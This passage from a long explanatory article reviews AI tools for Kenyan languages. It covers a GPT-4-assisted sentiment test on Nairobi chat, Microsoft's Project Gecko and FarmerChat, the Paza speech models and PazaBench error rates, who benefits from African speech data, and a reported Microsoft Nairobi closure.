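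Ochieng and colleagues take the missing answers as a sign that small changes in tone or phrasing can disrupt a model. That is possible, and an unanswered message is as bad for a facilitator as a missed one. But three models from different developers had almost exactly the same coverage, after answering at least 96% of the originals, and the paper does not explain why. If they had struggled with the language, they would probably have struggled to different degrees. A shared technical fault, such as an interrupted run or output the scoring program could not read, seems at least as likely.

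Another reason for caution about GPT-4's near-perfect result is that GPT-4 helped to make the test. It wrote three reversed versions of each message, selected the best one and helped to judge their quality, and two GPT-4 models were among those tested. The "correct" label was the feeling that GPT-4 had been told to produce. Six people who checked 50 of the reversed messages gave them 0.79 out of 1 for clearly reversing the feeling, compared with 0.98 from the GPT-4 judges. If people found about a fifth of the reversals unclear, a model that gets 98% of the labels "right" is partly matching the feeling GPT-4 was told to produce rather than the one Kenyan readers would find in the message.

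The reversed messages were also less like Nairobi chat. People rated their naturalness at 0.68, while the GPT-4 judges rated it at 0.97. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate when it made a message negative, and it often replaced local shorthand and mixed language with standard Swahili or English, which probably made the test easier. It also sometimes misinterpreted the original. "But kulinice" means "but it was nice", with Swahili grammar attached to the English word "nice". GPT-4 turned it into "but kulinice was disappointing", as though "kulinice" were the name of something.

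The researchers acknowledge much of this. They write that they did not independently validate GPT-4's selection of messages, call for human checks at every stage, and warn that one set of health chats from Nairobi may not represent other places. Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2026) also softened a conclusion in the abstract of the published version. According to the 2025 abstract, open models "often falter" when a message is ambiguous or its sentiment shifts, while the new one mentions only reduced stability among the smaller open models in the study. Even this narrower claim is hard to support from the effective F1 scores, though the weaker explanations from Mistral-7B, OpenChat-3.5 and LLaMA-3-8B do support it.

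Neither paper tested whether flagging messages would help a facilitator. Negative feeling is a rough guide to who needs attention. A bored teenager's good-night message counts as negative, while a calm question about a drug's side effects might be more urgent yet count as neutral. The models also classified each message alone, whereas a working tool could use the rest of the conversation.

### Evidence from newer models

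*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a later study of a related question, tested 121 models, including several from 2026, on the knowledge of Swahili that underlies early reading lessons. More than half the models scored at least 80%, the score of GPT-5.4 Mini, which ranked 65th. The test covers standard Swahili, which a model could know without understanding a teenager's messages.

Other results are less encouraging. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes joint testing by several countries, in which Kenya's AI safety institute found that models sometimes misread Swahili prompts and often mixed English into their replies. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini completed sentences that invited stereotypes in English and Swahili. Among Gemini's stereotyped completions, 40.1% of those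 in Swahili were neutral in tone, compared with 19.8% of those in English. The researchers thought weaker Swahili might explain the neutral tone. GPT-5.2's tone differed much less between the two languages. Both studies concern what models write, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models detect feeling in people's messages.

There is even less evidence on Sheng itself. Oketch and colleagues linked Sheng to errors in their Swahili health survey, but they found only 17 instances of it, and the link was statistically significant in only two of 16 comparisons. Code-mixing, with 245 instances, was significantly linked to errors in 13. Their error analysis covered four older language models and none of the large ones.

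*RideKE* (2025) provides a second collection of Kenyan posts that mix languages, this time from Twitter, with examples of Sheng. Language-detection software labelled 3,288 of the posts Indonesian and only 624 Swahili, presumably because it could not recognise much of the mixed or informal Swahili. None of these studies tests a 2026 model on Sheng or on code-mixed Nairobi chat. The newest models may well interpret "Kama hauko shule shindaapo" correctly, but nobody has yet published a test of whether they can handle such messages.

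## Building speech recognition and farm advice for Kenyan languages

O'Neill hopes that people will be able to ask a computer for what they want in ordinary language. The teenagers in the Nairobi chat groups could type, but many of the people she wants AI to reach read little, or write in one language and speak another. A Kenyan farmer may write in English, speak Kikuyu or Kalenjin, and use spoken Swahili with people from other communities. O'Neill's laboratory and Microsoft Research India found that farmers preferred to talk to software in their own languages, according to Microsoft Research's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority*, published in November 2025. Speech is therefore part of the access problem, though people without phones still couldn't use a voice interface.

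Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) report in *AfriVoices-KE* that Kenya has more than 60 languages and that over 50 of them have no public digital resources. More than 70% of the documented datasets for Kenyan languages contain only text, and a model cannot learn to recognise speech from text alone.

### One question through Project Gecko

Project Gecko is Microsoft Research's attempt to build AI tools for people whom English-centred systems serve badly, starting with small-scale farmers in Kenya and India. The Nairobi and India laboratories run it with a research group in the United States, and Microsoft credits 25 researchers, including O'Neill. The project's partner is Digital Green, a development organisation that began inside Microsoft Research India and has collected more than 10,000 farming videos in over 40 languages and dialects. Digital Green also runs FarmerChat, an AI assistant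 for farmers and the extension workers who advise them.

A farmer in Nyeri County might ask FarmerChat, in Kikuyu, why the leaves on her beans are turning yellow. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text. A system called MMCTAgent then breaks the question into smaller parts and searches the videos' images and audio transcripts. It drafts an answer, and a built-in "critic" checks the draft for accuracy and relevance. The farmer gets a written answer in English, a spoken one in Kikuyu, and a Kikuyu video that starts at the relevant part. Tanuja Ganu of Microsoft Research India gives the example of a 30-minute video that opens at 3 minutes 50 seconds and answers the question in about two minutes.

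The videos address the knowledge problem by giving MMCTAgent access to advice that farmers and extension workers helped to make. Local vocabulary is still difficult. Ganu notes that the word for the same thing can differ between districts.

Every later step depends on accurate transcription. If the software transcribes the name of a pest incorrectly, MMCTAgent may find a good video about the wrong pest, and the critic will probably approve the answer because it matches both the video and the transcribed question. Microsoft's article gives no figures for how often the critic catches mistakes.

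It gives no figures for the main claims about farmers either. Microsoft reports that field studies in Kenya and India showed better responses, usability and trust than with leading general models. A later page, Microsoft Research's *Project Gecko*, calls the improvements in the Kenyan pilots "measurable" but doesn't give the measurements. The team used studies with more than 130 farmers to improve FarmerChat, adding clarifying questions, follow-up reminders and ways to share advice with other farmers. A farmer in Bihar, India, said she was seeing better results in her fields, which is encouraging, but one account from India can't show whether yields or incomes rose, least of all in Kenya.

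### Where the 3,000 hours came from

Microsoft says the team refined its speech models with 3,000 hours of crowd-sourced recordings from Kenyan partners. These are almost certainly the AfriVoices-KE recordings. Wanzare and colleagues at five Kenyan universities and a technology network collected them as the Kenyan part of a larger project, African Next Voices. The collection has 3,005 hours from nearly 4,700 people in Dholuo (the language of the Luo), Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. It does not include Swahili, the sixth language in Microsoft's models.

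In about a quarter of the recordings, people read sentences aloud. In the rest, which are unscripted, they answer a question or describe a picture for up to 90 seconds. More than a third of the hours concern farming and food, which suits FarmerChat. Transcribers had finished only 60% of the unscripted Dholuo, compared with all of the unscripted Maasai and Somali.

The project paid contributors 2,000 Kenyan shillings, about $16, for each hour of speech that passed its checks. Contributors who read sentences aloud recorded about 350 an hour but needed 800 to 1,000 for an approved hour, so they may have recorded for more than two hours to earn that sum. Some people were reluctant to give their ID and phone numbers, and others doubted they would be paid. Local organisers they already trusted helped persuade them.

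The speakers do not closely resemble the farmers Gecko is meant to help. About 64% had a college or university education, and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school. Only 5% gave an age over 40, although nearly 40% of ages are missing. The recording app also failed on many older, cheaper phones. A model trained on these voices could do well in tests but still perform poorly on the speech of elderly farmers.

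### How to score a transcript

Researchers judge speech recognition software by comparing its output with a human transcript and counting the changes needed to turn one into the other:

error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ length of the correct transcript

Word error rate measures mistakes in whole words, while character error rate measures them letter by letter. Suppose a speaker says "ninakupenda" (Swahili for "I love you") and the software transcribes it as "ninampenda" ("I love him or her"). The only word is wrong, so the word error rate is 100%. Turning "ku" into "m" takes one substitution and one deletion in an 11-letter word, so the character error rate is 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%.

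A single Swahili word can contain a subject, tense, object and verb, so word error rate counts all of it as wrong even if only one letter is. Character error rate is fairer to small mistakes, but a low score can hide a change in meaning, such as who is loved. Either rate can exceed 100%, because errors are divided by the length of what the speaker said, and a model can add extra words.

### What Paza improved

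In early 2026 the Nairobi laboratory released Paza, a set of speech models whose name comes from the Swahili for raising one's voice. All three models adapt existing ones, although an earlier Microsoft article had described the Gecko team as building speech models "from scratch". According to Microsoft Research's launch announcement, *Paza*, the researchers retrained only the audio parts of Microsoft's Phi-4. For Meta's MMS, they trained a small add-on for each language and left most of the shared model unchanged. They retrained all of OpenAI's Whisper, which had supported only one of Paza's six languages, according to a copy of Microsoft's model card hosted by FriendliAI.

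Whisper also sometimes repeats words or keeps producing text after the speaker has stopped. To fix this, the researchers estimated how many words per second people say in each language and cut off any output beyond that limit. This is sensible, but it can lower the error rate without making the model any better at recognising speech.

The launch announcement charts error rates for the six languages before and after fine-tuning, and describes the Phi-4 gains as consistent across all six. A paper by four members of the laboratory, not including O'Neill, prints figures for two of the models. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 39 African languages in *PazaBench*. The table shows the median, or middle, result for some of them. Speed is the number of seconds of audio a model transcribes per second on a powerful data-centre processor.

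| Model | Character error | Word error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, original | 85% | 123% | 27 |
| Phi-4, Paza version | 46% | 96% | 40 |
| Whisper Turbo, original | 74% | 97% | 162 |
| Whisper Turbo, Paza version | 62% | 96% | 62 |
| Parakeet (Nvidia) | 48% | 97% | 2,182 |
| MMS (Meta), original | 16% | 52% | 304 |
| Omnilingual, smallest version (Meta) | 16% | 54% | 639 |
| Omnilingual, largest version (Meta) | 9% | 34% | 7.5 |

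The table is a poor guide to how well Paza transcribes Kikuyu, because the researchers fine-tuned Paza for six languages and the other 33 dominate the median. On that measure, Paza's Phi-4 model barely beats Parakeet, which Muchai and colleagues class as an English-only model, and is far behind Meta's models. The table does show that fine-tuning changed Phi-4's output in the other languages too, since the median could hardly have fallen so far otherwise. Phi-4 may have learned something useful about related languages, or it may have stopped producing so much irrelevant text.

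Microsoft's *Paza*, a page for developers, claims that the models outperform earlier leading systems on the six languages. It also reports that adding 20% of data similar to the test recordings cut character error by up to 83% for models built around a language model. That best-case figure is relative to the starting error rate, so it could mean a drop from 30% to about 5%, or from 90% to about 15%, which is still a lot of errors.

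According to the same page, performance levelled off at around 150 to 300 hours of transcribed speech. Wanzare and colleagues collected at least 500 hours in each of their five languages, so once the transcripts are complete, more hours of the same kind may add little. Recordings of older people, or of languages that have no data yet, would probably help more. However, the plateau may depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1 to 400 hours of speech in 13 languages. MMS was among the two that learned most from very little data, while Whisper had advantages with moderate amounts and XLS-R made better use of additional hours.

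### The leaderboard and its rivals

PazaBench is also a public leaderboard, which Microsoft launched with 39 African languages. Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard* now covers 61 languages and 53 models. Microsoft's claim that it is the first speech recognition leaderboard for low-resource languages is doubtful, because Muchai and colleagues themselves cite SimbaBench, which covered 61 African languages in 2025 and also has a leaderboard. Their work adds a systematic comparison of accuracy with speed, which matters to anyone paying for the computing.

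The two benchmarks use different recordings, so their scores are not comparable, but SimbaBench provides independent evidence on fine-tuning. In *Voice of a Continent*, Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models with about five hours of speech per language. MMS's average character error rate fell from 35% to 17% and its word error rate from 76% to 48%. For Seamless, another Meta model, the word error rate fell from 147% to 42%. But on one set of Zulu telephone recordings, fine-tuning made Seamless slightly worse, while the fine-tuned Whisper did well.

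Neither set of averages measures how well the models recognise a farmer's speech in a noisy field. Muchai and colleagues did not test how the models handle noise or how results differ between groups of speakers, and they leave code-mixing for future work. They also warn that some models may have been trained on the public test recordings. Paza has an advantage in the Kenyan languages because the leaderboard tests it on held-out recordings from the same collection that supplied much of its training data.

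### Was O'Neill right about fine-tuning?

O'Neill warned in her keynote that fine-tuning a model or supplying it with documents would probably not make up for a narrow original design. Gecko relies on both methods, since Paza fine-tunes models built elsewhere and MMCTAgent looks up information in videos.

For transcription, the warning looks too pessimistic. Fine-tuning on five hours of speech per language halved MMS's character error rate without a redesign of the model. The fine-tuned MMS still got nearly half the words wrong on average, though, so it is debatable whether it works "well". The approach can produce better results for a better-supported language such as Swahili. Msingi AI, a developer outside Microsoft, fine-tuned Paza's Whisper model again for Swahili to create *sauti-asr*, and reports a word error rate of 13.7% and a character error rate of 3.9% on 500 Kenyan samples. The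 model is weaker when speakers mix Swahili with English, and it has trouble with names and numbers.

Meta's Omnilingual models offer some support for O'Neill's view that developers should plan for many languages from the beginning. Meta built the models to cover more than 1,600 languages, and they have the lowest error rates in PazaBench by a wide margin. But O'Neill also wants developers to build with the people who will use the tools, which these scores don't measure.

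The Paza team put early Kikuyu and Swahili versions on phones, and farmers pointed out which errors were most disruptive. An error rate cannot show this, because it counts a misspelt greeting and a misheard pesticide equally. Microsoft says the feedback guided later fine-tuning. This plausibly helped, but Microsoft has not compared a model trained with the feedback to one trained on the same recordings without it. On present evidence, local recordings improved transcription, and according to the model card, differences between languages are due to the amount of training data.

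Transcription is also an easier case than the ones O'Neill mainly had in mind. A recording usually has one correct transcript, which developers can use to train a model. Good advice about a failing crop depends on the soil, the weather and what the farmer can afford, and better speech recognition cannot provide that knowledge. Paza still seems compatible with O'Neill's position, since in the 2025 article she called for new methods of fine-tuning and evaluation, developed with linguists, social scientists and the communities concerned.

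### Should a global company do this work?

Microsoft can pay for computing that many African groups struggle to afford. The team trained Paza's Whisper model on eight data-centre processors, and Muchai and colleagues ran 52 models on nearly 200,000 recordings. The laboratory has also released MMCTAgent's code and guides for other developers. Msingi AI's Swahili model, which builds on Paza, shows that outsiders can use the results, but it's hard to tell how much Paza contributed without a score for the unmodified Paza model.

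The release is only partly open. Paza's training data includes a proprietary Kikuyu dataset, which Microsoft also used in the Kikuyu tests, so outsiders cannot reproduce those scores. In April 2026, Microsoft Research's *Paza* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed only two of the three models. In the model card, Microsoft recommends against commercial or real-world use without further testing. That warning is responsible, but it means others must do much of the work of turning a research model into a dependable service.

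A more basic objection, also raised in the white paper from the Nairobi workshop, is about who benefits from African data. AfriVoices-KE avoids the worst version of this problem because its contributors consented and were paid. But its licence lets anyone use the recordings, even commercially, as long as they give credit. Microsoft could therefore legally use 3,000 hours of Kenyan speech while keeping its own Kikuyu recordings private, which would be lopsided.

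In The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025), Vukosi Marivate, Ife Adebara and Lilian Wanzare, leaders of African Next Voices, describe collecting data as only the first step. They say African students and researchers also need lasting access to computing power, training and suitable licences. They have not directed this argument at Paza, but a company could release an excellent Kikuyu model and still fall short of their standard if Kenyan researchers were no better able to build the next one.

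African Next Voices is recording five languages in Kenya, five through an organisation in Nigeria and seven in South Africa. It builds on the work of Masakhane and of companies such as Lelapa AI. The project is led locally but depends mainly on the Gates Foundation for funding, with some money from Meta. The foundation paid for all of AfriVoices-KE.

These projects are not opposed to Microsoft. Marivate helped O'Neill organise the 2023 workshop, and Paza depends heavily on recordings that Wanzare's team collected. But speech recordings were the scarce resource, and Kenyan institutions gathered them. Other developers can do the fine-tuning. *ASR Whisper 51 African Languages*, an adaptation of Whisper by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, includes every Paza language except Maasai. Microsoft's involvement probably meant that the Kenyan models were released sooner and documented better, but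 smaller organisations could probably have built them too.

### The reported closure in Nairobi

Outside control also means decisions made elsewhere can end local work. Wakoba (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk* that on 12 October 2026 Microsoft told staff at its Africa Development Centre, an engineering hub in Nairobi, that it planned to close the centre. Fewer than 10 of about 400 employees might remain. Microsoft had already closed the centre's Lagos counterpart in 2024.

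A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed only "proposed changes to our engineering operations" and said the company would keep employees in the country, according to a Capital FM story that appeared as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Capital FM reported that only part of the centre would close.

O'Neill's laboratory is separate from the centre but has close ties to it. Microsoft's *Institute will work on new technologies that improve productivity and society* (2020) announced that the new institute would share the centre's premises. The institute has since become part of Microsoft Research, so it may escape cuts to engineering. However, Wakoba reported that Microsoft had not said whether the changes would affect it.

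Later news does not settle whether the laboratory closed. On 27 October, TechCentral's *Microsoft offers voluntary severance to 60 000 staff as AI bill mounts* (2026) reported an offer to more than a quarter of the company's workforce, without singling out Nairobi. The November PazaBench paper still lists its four authors at Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi. That suggests the laboratory was still operating, though researchers often write papers months before they appear. If it closed, the Kenyan universities would still have their recordings and developers could keep using the models they had downloaded, but someone else would have to maintain the leaderboard and continue the work with farmers.
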